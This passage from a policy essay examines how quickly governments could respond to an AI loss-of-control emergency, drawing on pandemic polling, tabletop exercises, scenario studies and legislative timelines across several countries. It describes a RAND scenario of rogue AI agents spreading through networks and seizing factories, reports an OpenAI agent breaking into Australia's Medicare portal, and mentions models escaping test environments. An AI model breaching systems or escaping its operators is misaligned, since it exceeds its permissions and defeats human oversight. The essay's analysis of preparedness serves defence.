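Willingness to give up rights also varied within countries. People in the lowest income quarter were 14 percentage points less willing than those in the highest. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the disease had hit Black communities harder. Alsan and colleagues connect this to the long struggle for civil rights and to Black Americans having fewer other routes to political influence, such as donations. Supporters of the governing party were 4 points more willing than other people.

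Alsan and colleagues tested whether fear itself changes people's views by running an experiment within the longer survey, in every country except China. They showed a random half of respondents how an epidemic grows exponentially, how it can overwhelm hospitals and how social distancing slows it. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health made people 16 percentage points more willing to give up their own rights. But the material raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so seeing it raised willingness by about two points.

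The weekly survey showed an effect in the same direction. People worried more when local deaths rose, and the same one-unit increase in worry made them about 10 points more willing to give up rights and 23 points more willing to suspend democratic procedures.

Willingness had fallen by up to a fifth of a standard deviation by mid-June 2020, as the first wave passed and people became less worried. A government whose emergency measures work may therefore lose support for them while it still needs them.

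In another experiment, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, 2023) surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. The people who were told this became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them in the long run. In a real emergency the public would hear about both the danger and the abuses, and its consent would depend partly on which it heard about more.

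These were stated preferences, but in a separate sample they correlated with people's choices about whether to promote petitions against lockdowns and donate the researchers' money to civil liberties groups. A bigger difficulty in applying the results to AI is that respondents in 2020 could follow the death toll on the news. If a dangerous AI system caused no visible harm until late, a government would have to ask for sacrifices before most people were frightened enough to accept them.

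### What American polls on AI can predict

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

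Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Poll respondents give up nothing by saying that companies should meet safety standards, but halting frontier AI might lower the value of people's pensions or take away a tool they use at work. Most respondents in the AP-NORC poll also called economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of innovation. They rated each goal separately, so they could endorse all of them, but a government that halted AI development would have to choose between them.

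People also want AI to slow down for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stopping companies from training more powerful models might do little to protect his job, since self-driving trucks do not need the most capable AI.

A climate policy that is popular in surveys can still be voted down when it comes with a price. Surveys suggested that most people in Washington State favoured a tax on carbon, but in November 2018 about 57% of the state's voters rejected a carbon fee, after oil companies spent around $30 million campaigning against it.

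Consent may also depend on who would hold the new powers. Two-thirds of the adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. He has resisted slowing it down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Some people who want stricter control of AI might oppose giving him emergency powers over it.

The polls are reasonable evidence that American politicians could propose AI safety rules without offending most voters, but much weaker evidence of whether those voters would put up with a costly year-long halt.

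### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

Crisis exercises test officials instead of the public. In Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons spent three days dealing with an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the outbreak's seventh week, with the health service nearly overwhelmed.

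The official report, written in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. One concern was that social care might not be able to cope with the patients hospitals planned to move there to free beds. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, the government had finished work on only eight of the 22. Officials had set aside much of the rest in 2018 and 2019 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many of them untested.

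The government did act on the legal lessons of Cygnus. Officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. As in the 1930s, Britain prepared legislation more readily than it funded the capacity to carry it out.

Acting on all 22 lessons would not have made Britain ready for COVID-19. The exercise's designers had chosen influenza and assumed that it was already widespread, so the players never had to decide whether to stop it from spreading. The government had rehearsed something closer to COVID-19 that February, in a smaller exercise called Alice. It dealt with MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment.

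### Rehearsing an AI crisis

American officials and companies held their first joint AI incident exercise in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, but the organisers did not say what incident they simulated. RAND, an American research organisation, has since published more detailed accounts of its own exercises.

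In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) gave four groups the same two-hour scenario. Players acted as the president's senior national security officials. Their briefing described a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted self-driving vehicles, drones, water and power.

The players' first concern was whether China had done it. If so, they would consider it an act of war and would want to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down computer networks, and the United States could hardly seek that help while also trying to deter China. Players found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

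In the second round, set a week later, the four groups learned that AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, attack the agents and cooperate with other countries, including China. But they did not know which systems to disconnect first, whether the government could disconnect them, or how doing so would affect the economy.

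The groups' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications it would need to organise an attack. Two groups discussed how to guide the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

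In the first round the players were slow to recognize what had attacked them, and in the second they were slow to implement a response. RAND partly built in the first delay by withholding the culprit's identity, then revealed it after one simulated week, though a real investigation might take much longer. The second delay is more informative. Even after the players knew what had attacked them, they had no plan for shutting systems down and did not believe the government had one.

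*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

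They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the state had funded a dangerous product. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Restricting FlowGPT could no longer solve the problem, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

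A third set of exercises simulated a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report running the scenario ten times with 119 participants. Above all, participants wanted better systems for detecting outbreaks early. Their other recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them.

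Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been preparing for the public and Washington to turn against them after a catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays Axios reporting. They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that disables something like banking or the internet. Governments that still depend on developers for information when that happens may be dealing with companies that have practised the political side of the crisis more than ministers have.

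All these exercises are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting decisions. Only 17 of the 50 players in RAND's four rogue-AI sessions were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND invited many of the players because they already worked on AI or were interested in it, so they probably accepted the premise more readily than a typical cabinet would. They also didn't have to persuade a legislature or answer company lawyers. A two-hour game can't show whether real danger would make ministers more cautious or much more decisive.

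RAND may repeat the rogue-AI scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those sessions with the earlier ones would give some idea of whether identifying the attacker sooner leads to faster decisions, or whether players disagree about other things instead.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Scenario studies can cover more kinds of crisis than exercises, but their authors have to judge for themselves how a government would perform. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US federal government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system that accelerates AI research escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons.

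Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses from the first warning onward. Federal rules at the time required companies to report the results of formal safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that staff noticed in other ways. An official who heard about a problem might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why an AI system that was good at AI research threatened national security. The government also had few plans for what to do next. They wanted it to halt development, secure the model and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting a runaway acceleration in AI research. They recommended that it prepare through regular interviews with company staff, a hotline, inspectors inside AI companies, a dedicated emergency office and drills.

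Some of the law has changed since then. Trump revoked the executive order behind the federal reporting rules in January 2025. California has required large developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws help with detection, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that a reporting duty depends on somebody in government being able to investigate and contain what a company reports. The central premise of the first scenario has also become more realistic, now that AI systems do a growing share of the leading companies' research.

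Mengesha and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on guessing which crisis is most likely. They begin with four kinds of threat: loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three features, each with two possible values, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether a few actors or many have the AI system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. This makes it harder to produce eight scenarios that are nearly the same.

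They then list 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target. For example, combining "contain" with "computing power" gives the ability to cut off an AI system's computers. For each scenario, raters answer yes or no to three questions: whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Raters also score the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

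A government can use the same ratings to apply different priorities. The "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability is relevant and

effectiveness ≥ 2 and side effects ≤ 2

Suppose raters give the power to cut off computers an invented score of 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects in one scenario. The power passes the rule in that scenario. If the raters also judge that a government could not improvise it, the government should build it in advance.

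The raters judged that governments could generally improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in the pilot. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail. The shortfall, meaning the capabilities a scenario required but a government could not improvise, was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could handle more of the response.

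Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the rule counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. Coordination requires few resources and nearly always helps, so it is a sensible place to start, but it would seldom end the emergency by itself. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis now and checking which companies and allied regulators it could call on.

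At most two people rated each capability in the study by Mengesha and colleagues, and they imagined a generally competent government, so the results do not show what Britain or the United States has already prepared. The findings resemble those of Wasil and colleagues and of RAND, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues drew on both groups' earlier work when listing the actions a government might need.

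When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues picked the more severe. They compared their scenarios with the five possible futures that the British government published in 2026 to test its policies, described in Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those futures, but most could not happen in "Slow Burn", the one least like a rapid take-off. If AI progress turned out that way, a government that had followed the method would have prepared for many crises that did not happen.

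A list of scenarios can distort preparation, as it did in American emergency planning. In the mid-2000s the Department of Homeland Security used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, to decide which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues note that the scenarios continued to shape the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

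## How fast governments have acted on AI so far

Outside of exercises, governments have been responding to AI for several years. Four dates matter for each measure: when a warning became hard to ignore, when somebody proposed a rule, when the rule became law, and when companies had to obey it. The last two can be years apart, so a government can say it has regulated AI long before anyone has to change what they do.

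### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. It had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member governments were still working on the text, so they had to add a chapter on these models. A year later, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties on such models out of the Act, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

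Most of the EU's AI Act did not apply at once. The bans started in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and many companies lobbied for more time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The last of these duties will therefore start more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

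The amendment took only eight months. It came into force six days before the first deadline it postponed, and that deadline gave everyone involved a reason to finish.

The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission's proposal had not included one. Around the new year, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the results spread publicly. Legislators then added the ban while negotiating the Omnibus. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the start date as December, about eleven months after the scandal.

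The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has much more to do with loss of control than the high-risk duties or the nudification ban. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, and it can also tell them to restrict or withdraw a model. This gave Europe something like a power to stop a dangerous product, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company in California could use a new model to automate its own research for months before the European rules applied.

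One of the fastest restrictions on a leading AI system was imposed under a much older law. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI under the EU's general privacy law to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The regulator already had the authority it needed, and OpenAI could comply by blocking one country, but neither would help against a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

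### Britain

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan in weaker terms in the King's Speech that July, but more than two years later it has not introduced a bill.

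In the meantime Britain has relied on companies voluntarily letting its AI Security Institute test new models. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists for this work. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep its access to models before release. If it had to negotiate access again in an emergency, several weeks would be a long time.

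Members of Parliament therefore tried to use an existing bill. The technology department had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the duties of companies that run essential services and the computer systems behind them (DSIT, 2025). Four weeks before its introduction, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (quoted by the House of Lords Library). The bill as introduced did not specifically address this danger.

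In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed a small change to a bill that would require companies to report serious incidents. When deciding whether an incident was serious enough to report, companies would have to consider whether an autonomous system had failed in a way not seen before in their sector, even if somebody had prevented the damage. The government resisted the change, calling the bill "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

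The Labour MP Alex Sobel made a bolder proposal. His clause, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly reported that other MPs backed the idea and that it was meant for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. The bill went to the Lords in June without the clause.

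In July, parliamentarians complained that the UK's cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Peers also asked for a shutdown power, through an amendment from the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) raises the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. A British minister could switch off a data centre in Britain, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

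On 12 October Narayan announced that officials were developing plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. On legislation, he promised only to consider changes to the cyber bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. Spencer had asked for something similar eight months earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the minister promising to "legislate wherever necessary" and telling AI companies not to release systems they cannot control, though he had no statutory power to make them comply.

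The government had made more progress in securing its own computers, which it could do without anyone's permission. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended the work.

### The late amendment to the cyber bill

A week after the statement, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. It is in effect a small enabling act, which would leave the details to regulations made after consultation with industry.

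Smith (2026) interprets the clause considerably more broadly in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it for refusing.

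Smith complained mainly that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government had added it at the last stage that allowed substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But at that stage MPs mostly decide whether to accept the Lords' changes, often after a short debate. They had spent weeks on the original bill in committee, but the government was still refusing to mention AI in it then.

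Her complaint is therefore fair, although the government caused the problem more by acting late than by acting fast. If ministers had accepted an AI clause in February, both Houses would have had months to improve it. The Hansard Society's *Who Controls UK Immigration Law?* cites the AI amendments to another measure, the Crime and Policing Bill, as an example of rushed law-making.

Smith also fears that regulation will delay British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures show a disadvantage of being a separate market, but they are weak evidence about this clause, because the delays in Britain happened without any law on frontier AI.

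Two parliamentary committees found larger gaps. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reported that many existing laws might apply to AI but that no single body coordinated its regulation. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten weaknesses in the country's framework for AI safety. Some would slow recognition. For instance, the government has no legal right to see a model before release, and companies don't have to report AI incidents. The committee also found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which would delay authorisation. Ministers would have to fall back on the untried emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act.

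The cyber bill would fill part of the reporting gap. Regulated companies would have to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. That is fast enough to be useful, but the duties would fall mainly on the hospitals, utilities and technology suppliers that suffer an incident, rather than on the developer whose AI agent caused it, which might know sooner.

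Britain has moved faster on fake nude images. In June 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. The government had not yet brought the offence into force when the Grok scandal broke, but did so within weeks, in early February 2026.

### The United States

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. This changed no law, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare an emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed the speech.

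Sanders's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote it with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers.

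Control of Congress would help Democrats with the early steps. They will decide which bills get a vote, and Sanders is due to lead the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can call witnesses. But he would not lead the committee where his bill has stalled. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and President Trump could veto Sanders's bill. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto. In Tsebelis's terms, the election changed the preferences of two veto players, the House and the Senate, but not those of the third, the president.

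Another difficulty is that a senator worried about unemployment could agree with much of Sanders's speech and still vote against banning superintelligence. In arguing for urgency, Sanders stressed the economy and the possible loss of millions of jobs, and a 2025 report from his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million. A pause might slow these losses, but so might many milder measures.

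Other proposals are at an earlier stage and are not binding. California published recommendations on AI on 18 November 2026, and the next day Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

Congress has passed a narrower AI law, the Take It Down Act. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them. Her family struggled for months to get the pictures taken down. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The House passed it in April 2025 by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Publishing such images without consent became a federal crime immediately, but websites had another year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The law came about a year and a half after the incident, and the removal duty more than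 two and a half years after it, even though almost nobody in Congress opposed the bill.

The president can act faster without Congress. Joe Biden issued an order on reporting safety tests in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. The order, which Trump later revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### California's two attempts

California has come closest to testing how an AI bill's content affects its chances of becoming law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to sign each one.

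Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they didn't comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several prominent Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that the bill focused on a model's size instead of how people used it.

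Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the industry opposed it much less strongly than the first one.

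The comparison is imperfect because circumstances changed between the two bills. AI became more capable, and an expert group that Newsom had appointed recommended transparency rules, which gave him more political cover to sign the second bill. Even so, the legislature passed both, and only the one without the shutdown requirement became law. In an emergency, a government would most need the power to require a shutdown, and companies fight that power hardest.

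SB 53 also shows how much can depend on a definition. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but an incident qualifies only if it involves death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. A loss of control that involves none of these may not count, although it might be the warning a government most wants.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

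The delay of about three months was longer than the 60 days that the earlier hypothetical timetable allowed for recognition. The delay mattered little here because the agent did not go on to cause serious damage. If the agent had been copying itself, the government would have started its response about three months behind.

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In December 2025, it dropped the idea of a separate AI law and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. After the breach, ministers began planning new controls but had enacted none by early December.

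Australia's Parliament is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because it can pass popular measures quickly. In November 2024 it took just over a week to pass a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which most voters supported. It then gave the platforms a year to comply. It is too early to call Australia's response to the Medicare breach slow, because the government learned of the breach only about three months ago.

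### China

China is a useful comparison because its leaders do not need to win a contested vote. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version took effect on 15 August, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models started.

The regulator could issue these rules under existing laws, and the rules served the Communist Party's interest in controlling information. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and protect users. Even so, after companies and researchers objected to the draft, the regulator softened several demands, such as a duty to guarantee that training data was accurate, and exempted systems not open to the public.

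China's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. About twenty months after China published its revised plan, British ministers announced that they were developing a plan for incidents involving AI agents.

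It is hard to say how useful this planning is. The critical report on Exercise Cygnus eventually became public, but China publishes much less about how its exercises go. A local official who finds a dangerous system may also hesitate to report it.

China's government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 but has since turned to narrower rules and standards. Its leaders also want AI to drive economic growth, which a broad law could slow. They have put off that law even though they do not face the veto players that held up the EU's AI Act.

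### The dates together

The table starts each count from the event that made the problem hard for that government to ignore. Some of these choices are debatable, especially for loss of control, which has had no single event like an accident. For the American bill, the count starts from a public statement in May 2023, in which the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

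| Measure | Warning | Proposal | Law | Application | Time from warning to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | March 2023 | None needed | Existing privacy law | March 2023 | 10 days |
| China's generative AI rules | November 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 8½ months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | January 2026 | Early 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months |
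| US Take It Down Act | October 2023 | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 (crime), May 2026 (removal duty) | 19 months, then 31 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | November 2022 | 2022–2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 2 years 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | May 2023 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| EU high-risk duties | April 2021, the date of the proposal | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months, then 7 years 3 months |
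| UK frontier AI law | November 2023 | Promised July 2024 | None | None | More than 3 years so far |
| AI amendment to the UK cyber bill | October 2025 | October 2026 | Not yet | After further regulations | More than 13 months so far |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | May 2023 | By September 2026 | None | None | More than 3½ years so far |
| Australian controls after the Medicare breach | June 2026 (government told in September) | In preparation | None | None | About 6 months so far |

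None of the new statutes applied in full within six months of the warning. Chan and colleagues think AI progress could reach ten times its present pace in 17 months. Only the Chinese rules, the Italian order and the nudification ban would have been complete in that time.

### Why some measures were faster

Existing law made the biggest difference. Italy's regulator acted in ten days because the EU had passed a privacy law years earlier, and Biden could require reports because Congress had passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. Adding a measure to a bill already in progress also saves some time. The EU added its nudification ban to the Digital Omnibus, and the British government could introduce its AI clause within a week of saying it was considering changes. Both would probably have taken much longer as separate laws. But late additions get less scrutiny, and they have to suit the subject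 of the bill. A cyber security bill can easily include rules on reporting incidents, for example, but it is a poor place to decide whether companies may build superintelligence.

Narrow measures also face weaker opposition, so these two explanations are hard to separate. Hardly anyone will defend an app that makes fake nude images of children, but the high-risk duties affect banks, employers and the makers of medical devices, all of whom had reasons to ask for a delay. California's two bills are the best evidence that a measure's content matters, because the threat and the politicians were the same for both. Opposition does not explain all delays, though. The Take It Down Act faced almost none and still needed eleven months in Congress, which is roughly how long a popular measure takes when nobody treats it as an emergency.

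Visible victims also seem to help, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. Elliston Berry's case gave Congress a story that any member could understand. But an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude pictures of women in June 2019. The European ban took seven and a half years from then, about as long as the high-risk duties. Thousands of women and girls had become victims by the time legislators acted. The situation changed in January 2026, when the images appeared publicly on a major social network, where politicians could see them.

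All the fast measures followed harm that the law could still reduce, which is discouraging for loss of control of AI. A government that bans a nudification app too late has failed the people already hurt, but it can still protect others. If it acts too late on an AI system that has escaped its operators, it may not get a second chance.

The slow cases do not prove that democracies would be equally slow in an emergency. No government in the table believed it had only months to prevent a catastrophe, whereas British MPs in August 1939 could see a war coming. The Medicare breach is better evidence of how quickly governments would recognize a threat, because it was close to what people who worry about losing control of AI had predicted, and the government still heard about it months late.

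## Proposals for rapid change, tested against the evidence

Most plans for speeding up government action on AI involve doing part of the work before an emergency, such as passing laws, hiring experts or drafting an international agreement. Some campaigners think no response could be fast enough once the danger is plain, so they want states to halt the technology before then.

### Passing the law in advance

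In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, called for standby powers over AI. Its report, according to TIME, warned that British officials lacked the powers to respond to an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the report recommends letting the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

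These powers would shorten authorisation, and the reporting duty would help with recognition. Italy's order against ChatGPT showed how much time such powers can save. But Parliament would have to grant them before a disaster, and the British government still has not introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024. Ministers would then have to be willing to use the powers, and Chamberlain's government was often unwilling to use those it had.

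Restricting access would also work better against some dangers than others. Blocking a chatbot in Britain could help if terrorists there were using it to plan an attack, but it would do nothing about a model that was out of control in a Californian data centre.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants the state to be able to order an immediate AI shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. His new plan followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, so his reversal fits the theory that a large enough shock changes a veto player's position. He also took little political risk,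 because he leaves office in January 2027 and his successor will have to decide whether to sign any resulting law.

### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments postpone most big decisions about AI and spend heavily now on the ability to make them well. They think AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments need years to build the expertise to regulate it. They therefore want developers to report to the government, more legal protection for whistleblowers, and better-funded official testing of models. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts to advise officials in an emergency.

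Most of these measures would cost taxpayers money but companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The two would spend almost without limit on such measures because, if AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense.

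Their plan would shorten the time it takes to recognize a threat and implement a response. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the legal institute where they both work, has also called for mandatory incident reporting, saying that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. Past emergencies support the emphasis on preparation. Before COVID-19, Britain had drafted a pandemic bill but had not finished acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

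The same history makes it doubtful that governments will pay for capacity in time. The US agency that tests frontier models receives about a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. In June 2026 an executive order gave American officials 60 days to work out which frontier models should go through a voluntary government review before release. The deadline passed without a publicly confirmed process, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. If building capacity takes years, even a government that starts now could be too late for the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

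Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They accept that stopping an AI system that has escaped control would require quick executive action, but warn that a government could use the same authority to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries.

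Because of this caution, a government that followed their advice might see a danger early and have the right people to deal with it, yet still have to wait for new legislation. They themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

### Keeping an agreement on the shelf

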